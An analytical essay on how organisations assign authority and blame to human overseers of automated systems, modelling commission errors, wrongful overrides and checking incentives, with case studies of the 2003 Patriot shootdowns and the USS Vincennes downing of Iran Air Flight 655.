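# Who is held responsible when people oversee automated systems, and the errors that follow

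## Oversight rules and the mistakes an overseer can make

Human oversight means putting a person in charge of an automated system to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, and airlines and armies practised it long before that law existed.

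An organisation that appoints an overseer also teaches that person whose judgement counts and who answers for mistakes. A common claim is that overseers will accept a system's errors if the organisation presents the system as the authority, and will override its correct decisions if the organisation puts all the blame on them. People usually base this claim on two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares.

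Suppose, for example, that a town council pays its suppliers through a program that reads each invoice and recommends paying it or holding it back. A clerk looks at every recommendation before any money moves. If the recommendation stands unless the clerk can prove in writing that it is wrong, and nobody ever asks about payments the program cleared, the clerk has little reason to open an invoice. When the program clears a forged one, the council pays it. If instead the clerk answers personally for every bad payment and the council ignores the program's part in it, the clerk starts holding back anything that looks slightly odd, including invoices the program was right to clear, and honest suppliers wait for their money.

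### Authority, checking, accountability and blame

Oversight doctrine is the written rules, training and habits from which an overseer learns whose judgement counts and who answers for the result. In the 2024 paper, Kahn and colleagues say it can include formal guidance, procurement guidelines, audits, incentive programmes and stated priorities, as well as informal norms and training expectations. The informal parts can contradict the written ones. For example, a clerk may have full written authority to stop a payment but learn from supervisors' irritation never to use it.

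An organisation uses its doctrine to assign four separate things. Authority is the right to decide what to do when the person and the system disagree. Checking is the task of comparing the system's output with other evidence before the output takes effect. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it, and a person can feel it every working day even if nothing goes wrong. Blame is the formal or social penalty that falls on a person only after a bad outcome.

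These four are often split among different parties. In the British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues count as a case of over-reliance, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The Post Office accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. The sub-postmasters took the blame, although they had no authority to set the figures aside.

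The operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979, had authority over the machinery but lacked information about its condition. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining out of the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank from which the operators inferred it stayed full. Believing that there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how press coverage then focused on human error and gave far less attention to the design of the control room and the plant managers' neglect of maintenance. Her term "moral crumple zone" compares a person who is blamed for a failure despite having only limited control to the part of a car that absorbs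 the force of a crash.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that someone in such a position must meet to be an effective overseer. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A broken stop button gives the overseer no power, and neither does the chance to object when colleagues disregard the objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An overseer lacks self-control if the job is so dull that no normal person could keep their attention on it. On their account, a person who has power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible. An organisation can still blame somebody who lacks them, but blaming that person cannot make them an effective overseer.

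Overseers seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without one felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, accordingly separates permission to intervene from willingness to intervene, and lists risk tolerance and perceived responsibility under willingness. The second half of the two-part claim is mostly about willingness, since the clerk under the harsh rules has the same permissions and skills as before but expects different consequences for a mistake.

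### Following and overriding

When the system has produced an output, the overseer either follows it or overrides it, and the output is either right or wrong.

| | Overseer follows the system | Overseer overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Correct decision | Wrongful override |
| **System is wrong** | Commission error | Caught error |

A commission error is following the system when it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them complied. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the automation did not account for every error.

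A wrongful override is rejecting or reversing the system when it was right, as the Three Mile Island operators did when they shut off the pumps. Researchers who study wrongful overrides mostly write about algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines this as rejecting automated recommendations in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. But aversion is an attitude, and an operator can wrongly override a system without it. The Three Mile Island operators had no particular distrust of automatic pumps; they were responding to a misleading water level in a tank. Even in the table's cell for caught errors, an overseer can replace a wrong output with another wrong decision.

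The table leaves out one common mistake, the omission error, which Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, defines as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and its crew did not intervene until it ran aground. The table could cover such cases if the absence of an alarm counted as an output meaning "all clear". Reviewers do treat it that way, according to Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, even when there is no alarm only because the system cannot detect the problem. But an overseer who receives no alert does not know there is a decision to make, so a rule about whose judgment prevails in a disagreement does not help. Only the duty to check can help, which is another reason to keep that duty separate from authority.

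Over-trust covers both omission and commission errors. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, often causes them. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it in *Automation Bias* as the errors themselves, when they come from using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully. Jovchevski and colleagues narrow the definition by counting an error as bias only if the overseer could have recognised evidence against the system with reasonable effort. This excludes mistakes made under an impossible workload. It also means that a clerk who follows a nearly perfect program, with nothing else to go on, will sometimes make a commission error without bias. They call the bias weak when the overseer never looks at the contrary evidence, and strong when the overseer looks at it and follows the system anyway.

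### Counting both kinds of error

An experiment in Skitka's report shows how misleading a partial count of errors can be. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flight task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, that each required a button press. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong directive for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate.

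Over the whole task, students with the aid averaged more correct responses than students without it, 88.67 to 83.68, because the aid prevented more errors than it introduced. The new errors came on twelve events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Those twelve events alone would make the aid look harmful, but on the other 88, students with the aid responded correctly 83.03 times, against 71.85 for students without it. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and every error in the task counted the same, which is seldom true of real work.

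An overseer who makes more mistakes can still cost less, depending on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the council's program clears 1,000 invoices, 20 of them forged. A clerk who always follows it makes 20 commission errors. A clerk who fears blame holds back 100 invoices and catches 15 of the forgeries, which leaves 5 commission errors and 85 wrongful overrides, or 90 mistakes in total. If a forged invoice costs the council £10,000 and a needless delay £100, the fearful clerk's mistakes cost £58,500 and the other clerk's cost £200,000. If a forged invoice costs only £500, the fearful clerk's mistakes cost slightly more, at £11,000 against £10,000.

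A rule that lowers one kind of error can raise the other, but it does not have to. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that a person who relies heavily on a system cannot also be averse to it, but a person free of automation bias need not be averse. A clerk with a better way of spotting forgeries could reduce both errors. Rule-makers have nonetheless concentrated on automation bias. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand the systems' capabilities and limits, so that they can judge their use in context and mitigate automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the United Nations group on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias. Neither provision mentions the opposite error, although the Declaration's training could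 reduce that one too.

Accident records are skewed in the same direction because investigations start from harm and work backwards. As Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 paper, automation bias does not always end in catastrophe, and a commission error that does no damage usually goes uninvestigated. Wrongful overrides can be even less visible. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) pairs the *Royal Majesty* with paper mills whose operators rejected automated controllers. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the ship's grounding, but the mills lost only some of the benefit of their new equipment, which does not prompt an accident investigation. An accident file can therefore show that a mistake is possible under a given doctrine, and often how it came about, but it can't be used to calculate the rate of such mistakes because nobody recorded the uneventful decisions.

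Even a careful experiment may fill only part of the table. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists replaced their own figure with the AI's, which helped in 29 cases and hurt in 38. All 67 cases belong in the "follows" column. Whether the pathologists should have switched more often depends on how good the AI's advice was when they kept their own figure.

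A complete count also needs the system's record without an overseer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but often did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### What would support or undermine the claim

To test the first half of the claim, researchers could give overseers the same task and the same system, and vary only what the organisation tells them about the system's authority. If those told that the system has the last word made more commission and omission errors, that would support the claim. Klingbeil and colleagues report a result from a study close to this design. Players in a trust game first judged for themselves whether a partner would cooperate, and some then received advice. Among those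 who had judged the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. These players were not overseeing anything, and a label is much weaker than a doctrine, but the way the advice was presented did change how they responded to it.

The main rival explanation is that people may lean on automation because it saves effort, whatever the rules about authority. Skitka's students estimated their aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives. If effort explains most over-trust, rewriting the doctrine will change little. Reliability is also a confounder. Lyell and Coiera found in a review that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose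 accuracy varies, and organisations are most likely to defer to their most accurate systems. A comparison between two organisations with different equipment or workloads is therefore weak evidence.

To test the second half of the claim, researchers could compare overseers who carry all the blame with overseers who share it with the system's designers and managers. The claim predicts more wrongful overrides in the first group. Two other outcomes would count against it. Sole blame might make people check harder, so that both kinds of error fall. Or it might make them defer to the system to protect themselves. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably, but preferred to use them because the tools reduced their own professional risk. Much depends on which mistakes bring blame, since that sets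 the override threshold, meaning how likely a system error must seem before the overseer acts on it. The comparison should count how many correct outputs the overseers rejected, rather than total overrides, because some of the extra overrides will catch real errors.

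## How blame changes when an overseer checks and when they override

When the council's program recommends paying an invoice, the clerk can make two mistakes. Let A be the clerk's expected personal penalty for accepting a wrong output, such as a forged invoice, and O the expected penalty for overriding a right one, such as by withholding an honest supplier's money. Both depend on how often the mistake is discovered and how severe the penalty is. If one bad payment in ten leads to a reprimand that counts as 90 units of penalty, A is 9.

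Let p be the clerk's estimate, from whatever evidence is already to hand, of the chance that the program is wrong. If correct decisions cost the clerk nothing, accepting has an expected cost of pA and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)O. Overriding is cheaper when pA is greater than (1 − p)O, which rearranges to:

p > O / (O + A)

The fraction on the right is the override threshold. The table works it out for four doctrines, using invented numbers.

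| Doctrine | A | O | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate blame for both errors | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| System as authority | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Blame for errors let through | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Heavy blame for both errors | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

An overseer under the authority doctrine has to be 90% sure that the system is wrong before overriding it. An overseer who answers mainly for errors let through will override when just over 10% sure. If the penalties for overriding a right output (O) and accepting a wrong one (A) are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and multiplying both by five doesn't change it, because only the ratio of O to A matters. The common claim that blame makes people override too much therefore holds only when the blame is heavier for accepting a wrong output than for overriding a right one.

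McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use the same formula for a judge who must either jail a defendant or release them on bail, then add a penalty for mistakes that go against the algorithm's recommendation. If a released defendant reoffends, the judge may get into more trouble if the algorithm had recommended jail than if it had recommended release. For an overseer, such a penalty raises O. If A and O both start at 10 and the penalty adds 10 to O, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

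McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalty grows, people follow recommendations at least as often and the organisation's losses never fall. The losses come from judges who have information the algorithm lacks but no longer act on it. In some settings the organisation would do better to give no recommendation. These results don't depend on the judge thinking highly of the algorithm, so presenting a system as the authority could cause commission errors even among overseers who privately doubt it.

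A low threshold is sometimes right. If a forged invoice costs £10,000 and a needless delay £100, as before, the council would want the clerk to hold back any invoice with more than about a 1% chance of being forged. The clerk who answers for errors let through has a threshold of 10%, and so overrides too rarely for the council's good. If a forged invoice costs only £500, the council's ideal threshold is about 17%, and the same clerk overrides too often. A doctrine distorts decisions when its ratio of O to A differs from the organisation's ratio of costs.

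### The threshold in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes statistically how people and instruments tell a signal from background noise. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, from the response criterion, the strength of evidence an observer needs before reporting a signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to overseers, with the system's errors as the signal. They count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones, but detecting unfairness requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first.

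Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard formula for the best criterion. In the notation used here, the criterion equals the odds that an output is right, before the overseer looks at it, multiplied by O/A. Suppose again that the program clears 1,000 invoices, 20 of them forged, so that genuine invoices outnumber forged ones by 49 to 1. Under moderate blame for both errors, the clerk should hold an invoice back only if its appearance is at least 49 times as likely for a forgery as for a genuine invoice. Under the authority doctrine the figure is 441, and under blame for errors let through it is about 5.4. These criteria are equivalent to the thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, respectively.

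Suppose genuine and forged invoices each vary in how suspicious they look along a bell curve, with the two averages two standard deviations apart. Under moderate blame for both errors, the clerk stops about 3 of the 20 forgeries and wrongly holds 2 genuine invoices. Under the authority doctrine, the clerk stops almost nothing. Under blame for errors let through, the clerk stops about 11 forgeries but also holds 32 genuine invoices. If blame is moderate but the clerk has better evidence, so that the averages are three standard deviations apart, the clerk stops about 12 forgeries and wrongly holds two or three genuine invoices. That is about as many forgeries as under blame for errors let through, with less than a tenth of the wrongful overrides.

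Douer and Meyer also use the theory to measure how much a human operator contributes to what a combined system does. They measure this as the share of uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the machine's recommendation is known. It is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated. For an ideally rational operator of a weapon system that picks out targets, they calculate that the share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator and both have the same incentives, though the operator may still carry full legal responsibility for the outcome.

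Different incentives change that result. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% if the two use similar criteria, but 40% to 50% if their criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. In the invoice example, the clerk's criterion is nine times smaller under blame for errors let through than under moderate blame, a nearly tenfold gap. A rational overseer with lopsided incentives will therefore sometimes go against a machine that is better at the task.

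### When checking is worth the effort

Often the overseer can look for more evidence before deciding. The clerk might phone the supplier and ask whether it sent the invoice. Suppose a check takes time and effort equivalent to k = 0.3 and always reveals the truth, so the clerk then decides correctly. If the clerk would otherwise accept, the check avoids an expected loss of pA, so it is worthwhile when pA is greater than k. If the clerk would otherwise override, it is worthwhile when (1 − p)O is greater than k. Checking is therefore worthwhile when p lies between k/A and 1 − k/O.

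| Doctrine | Checks when p is between | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.2 | At p = 0.2 with no time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate blame for both errors | 0.03 and 0.97 | Accepts unchecked | Checks | Accepts |
| System as authority | 0.30 and 0.97 | Accepts unchecked | Accepts unchecked | Accepts |
| Blame for errors let through | 0.03 and 0.70 | Accepts unchecked | Checks | Overrides |
| Heavy blame for both errors | 0.006 and 0.994 | Checks | Checks | Accepts |

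At p = 0.01, accepting without a check has an expected cost of 0.1 when A is 10, which is less than the cost of checking. When A is 50, the expected cost is 0.5 and checking is worthwhile. The two overseers have the same override threshold, but only the one facing heavy blame checks the evidence.

When an output has a 20% chance of being wrong (p = 0.2), an overseer under the authority doctrine expects to lose 0.2 by accepting it and 0.3 by checking it. This overseer accepts without checking, and one accepted output in five is wrong. An overseer who answers for errors let through expects to lose 0.8 by overriding and more by accepting, so this overseer checks. If there is no time to check, this overseer overrides, and 80% of those overrides are wrong.

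It can be rational to skip a check. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar choice, in which a person either accepts an AI system's answer or works out their own. If a right answer is worth 10 units more to that person than a wrong one, and the effort of working it out takes away 1 unit, they do best to accept the system's answer even when the system is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. This holds even if they know both accuracies exactly.

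Holstein and colleagues then tested different rewards on 180 people who classified distorted images with AI advice. A bonus for correct independent answers, offered only on images where the AI had low confidence, reduced over-reliance and made the final decisions more accurate. A flat bonus on every image led participants to pursue the bonus even when doing so made their decisions less accurate.

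Overseers decide whether to check based on the effort and consequences they face themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system and verify the result, or hand it over without verifying. Because the worker and the employer value success, failure and effort differently, handing the task over can benefit the worker and harm the employer. A tiny difference in verification skill can also determine whether verifying is the worker's best choice, so an employer may get little warning before a worker stops checking.

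Real checks are seldom perfect, and they can be more or less thorough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that becomes more likely to find an error the longer it lasts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it adds ten hours of later work. Checking then saves time on average if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a worker who checks for the best length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, however many were wrong to begin with. This assumes the worker takes all ten hours into account. If the worker considers only the one hour they bear themselves and other people bear the other nine, the same formula gives 10% instead of 0.85%.

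More accurate systems make the incentive problem worse. With k at 0.3, an overseer who expects one output in 100 to be wrong needs an A above 30 before checking is worthwhile, and one who expects one in 1,000 needs an A above 300. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version for reviewers whose pay depends on the accuracy of their final answers. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers are neutral about risk, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Better-designed pay formulas can slow this growth, but pay must still rise without limit as p approaches zero.

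Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had already presented a formal model in which better AI reduces human effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational manager might delay adopting a better system, use it without an overseer and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

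Yin and colleagues instead propose that the organisation plant errors in a small random share of the system's outputs and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The incentive to check then depends on the rate of planted errors, which the organisation controls. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, and missing one costs the reviewer as much as missing a real one, an A of 6 is enough to make checking worthwhile however accurate the system is. The proof assumes that reviewers choose their effort before they know which tasks contain planted errors, so the method would work less well if those errors were easy to recognise.

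### Predictions about checking and overriding

The model predicts that how much overseers check depends on the blame for the mistake they would otherwise risk. Under the authority doctrine, an overseer at p = 0.2 would accept without checking, so raising the penalty for wrongful overrides from 9 to 900 would not lead to any more checking. Checking would increase only if A were higher.

Lopsided blame can also discourage checking. If A and O must add up to 10, splitting them evenly makes checking worthwhile for any p between 0.06 and 0.94. With the same total, the range starts at 0.30 under the authority doctrine. It stops at 0.70 under blame for errors let through, because an overseer who is fairly sure of an error and faces little blame for a wrongful override has no reason to confirm it. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found a parallel in machine learning. Engineers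 often train medical models with a heavier penalty for missing a disease than for a false alarm. This correctly steers the model's choices but can weaken its incentive to learn to tell the cases apart.

When one kind of error draws more blame than another, we should expect people to err toward the kind that draws less. Professional tennis offers some field evidence, although there the machine reviews the people. From 2006, players could challenge officials' line calls, which were then confirmed or reversed by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Reversing an "in" call during a rally settles the point, but after an "out" call is reversed, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too. Mistaken "out" calls therefore became more troublesome than mistaken "in" calls.

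In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 matches without Hawk-Eye challenges to 589 with them. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher with challenges. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. The officials' overall accuracy showed no sign of falling. Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and the estimate is less precise when it covers only events played under both sets of rules. But officials' close calls also shifted within matches, away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

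Wrongful overrides are likely to be most common where the overseer cannot check, either because time is short or because they have no independent evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong and the overseer is held responsible for errors they let through. With time to check, they catch all 20 errors and override nothing wrongly. Without time, they reject all 100 outputs, which stops the 20 errors but also blocks 80 correct outputs. Holding overseers responsible for missed errors could therefore work well in an accounts office and badly in a control room where decisions take seconds. Whether 80 wrongful rejections are too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does to the organisation. If an error really does nine times as much damage as a wrongful override, accepting all 100 outputs would be worse than rejecting them all.

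Experiments that vary accountability can test the prediction about checking. The prediction about direction can be tested in courts and clinics, which often punish one mistake more than its opposite. A fair test has to hold p steady, because doctrine may change p too. Overseers who are told that the system is the authority may conclude that it is seldom wrong. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs with nine figures each, and told it that errors were one-tenth as common as they were. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. Because the reviewer was a language model with explicit costs in its instructions, the result is weak evidence of how strongly people would react.

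### Where the model breaks down

People don't always weigh the consequences before they stop paying attention. Skitka's students thought their aid was right about 81% of the time, so p was about 0.19. At that level, checking is worthwhile if a mistake is more than about five times as bad as the effort of glancing at the gauge, yet they mostly followed the aid's directives when these were wrong. Perhaps mistakes had almost no consequences for them, or perhaps they weren't calculating at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists poor interfaces, too little viewing time and gaps in attention, motivation or training as reasons an overseer may never detect the relevant cue, and more blame won't fix an unreadable display.

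According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act requires the companies that provide AI systems to make overseers aware of automation bias. But the organisations that use these systems control many of the causes of that bias, including motivation and how work is organised.

When errors are rare, overseers have less incentive to look for them, and human inspectors also miss a larger share of them. If a check catches only half of the errors present, it is worthwhile only when half of pA is greater than k, so A has to be twice as large. If the share caught falls as the system improves, A has to grow even faster than 1/p. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds a limit on capacity, which applies even to motivated reviewers. If AI tools triple the number of applications a review agency receives, and better screening makes each review half as likely to go wrong, the agency still ends up with 50%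 more harmful approvals.

The model also has only one overseer. Suppose two people review each output, with A at 10 and p at 0.05. Either alone would check, since accepting has an expected cost of 0.5. But if each believes the other will catch half of the errors, the expected cost of accepting drops to 0.25, which is less than the cost of checking. Both then accept without looking, so the output is less safe than it would be with one reviewer.

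## Air defence: the Patriot and Aegis records

The US Army uses Patriot on land, and the US Navy uses Aegis on warships. Both systems use radar to follow aircraft and missiles, and guide interceptor missiles towards threats. Operators call the radar's record of one moving object a track. Before anyone fires, the crew or the computer must classify a track as friendly, hostile or unknown. They base this on the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio signal that prompts an aircraft's equipment to send back a code.

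Either system can leave more or less of this work to the computer. Kahn and colleagues match up the settings, from the least automated to the most:

| What people still do | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify each track and decide whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Decide whether to fire, after the computer has identified the track | Automatic identification mode | Identification rules that the crew can switch on separately |
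| Fire at the threats that the computer has picked out | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM |
| Stop the system if it is about to fire wrongly | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special |

On the last row, the person has only a veto, and the system fires if nobody uses it.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy used two similar systems, Patriot and Aegis, in opposite ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and the Army trained crews largely through rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even when the computer could do it, and its training material warned that the equipment might fail. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner although the ship's computer held correct data about it.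 The first case looks like over-trust and the second like a wrongful override, so the pair seems to fit the two-part claim well, but Kahn and colleagues conclude only that organisations shape automation bias and that accidents can happen under either approach.

### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army's attitude to this mode changed. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of the 2003 shootdowns.

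When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control directly. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the war left the Army overconfident. It gave operators less training, staffed its crews with less experienced people and continued to favour automatic mode. He warned against this in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

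Hawley has an obvious interest in a story that proves him right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reached a similar view of the 2003 war. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

### The Tornado and the F-18

Patriot batteries were used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. A third incident often listed with these two was not a Patriot error, since an American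 aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

In the first incident, the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A correct IFF reply could have cleared it, but the military IFF mode performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many training exercises. The crew also had few people to ask. The Defense Science Board describes a Patriot battery as "very much alone", and says its closest connection is to its own battalion headquarters and is sometimes weak. The battery fired, which the rules on self-defence permitted. Hawley says the crew did what the Army had trained it to do.

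Commanders then tried to get what Hawley calls a "second look" before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The F-18 shootdown happened under this arrangement:

1. The system reported a ballistic missile. There was no missile, and investigators later put the false track down to electromagnetic interference between radars.
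2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the batteries to prepare, and did not intend them to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten. The first launcher to become ready fired.
4. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker, found the F-18 and hit it.

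Most likely, a person approved the shot at the Tornado and nobody decided to shoot at the F-18. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. If Hawley is right about the mode of the F-18 batteries, this must describe the Tornado. Hawley does not give the Tornado battery's mode, but he says the standby order let units "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that they were already using it. The two accounts are consistent if the batteries ran automatically against ballistic missiles and semi-automatically against other targets. Hawley's phrase for the F-18 batteries, "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", suggests that they could.

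Shooting down the Tornado was therefore a commission error, made under a doctrine that presented the system as the authority. It fits the first half of the claim, but it may not meet Jovchevski and colleagues' narrower test for automation bias. IFF was working badly and communications were weak, so the crew perhaps had no evidence available that contradicted the system.

The loss of the F-18 is weak evidence for or against the claim that more authority makes people more sceptical. Commanders had just moved control towards people, and the system still shot down a friendly aircraft. That would count against the claim if the tactical director had examined the false track and let the shot go ahead. But he did not know he was making that choice, because one order both prepared the launchers and released them. The accident does show that a new right to decide can fail if the control used to exercise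 it also does something else, and if the people holding that right do not know what mode the machine is in.

Someone could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought the evidence was good enough to justify aborting it, and recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight, since he doubts the crew even knew they had hit an aircraft.

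After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' right to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles during the war. No more ballistic missiles arrived either, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

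Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 to 1. Up to about 60 batteries were operating, and together they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to occur.

If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The actual record was that two of the 11 targets Patriot fired at (18%) were not missiles. This is close to the one-in-five chance of error at which the overseer in the earlier invoice example, under the authority doctrine, accepts the system's output without checking.

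Firing without a check can still be the better choice at that error rate. With an 18% chance of error and no time to learn more, firing is better if letting a real missile through is more than about 0.22 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A missile that might carry a chemical warhead could easily meet that condition. But the error rate differed greatly between types of target. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles, and the only supposed anti-radiation missile that Patriot fired at was the Tornado. A crew that trusted the system equally on both types was assuming that its good record against ballistic missiles also applied to anti-radiation missiles, against which the system had no successes in the war.

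The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training. The Army changed its doctrine. It accepted that the system is not always right, added supervision to the chain of decisions, and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen the training by much. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occur in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events depart from the script. He gives no counts, so the changes may have made such mistakes less frequent without ending them.

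### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, drew on an unusually good record. The ship's tapes held second-by-second data on the aircraft and on most of the buttons that operators pressed, but not on what the captain, Will Rogers, and his chief adviser on air defence did at their own consoles.

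The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. Standing orders required American ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". About three minutes after take-off, an operator reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and a colleague tagged the track as an F-14 on a large shared display. One officer told the captain that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

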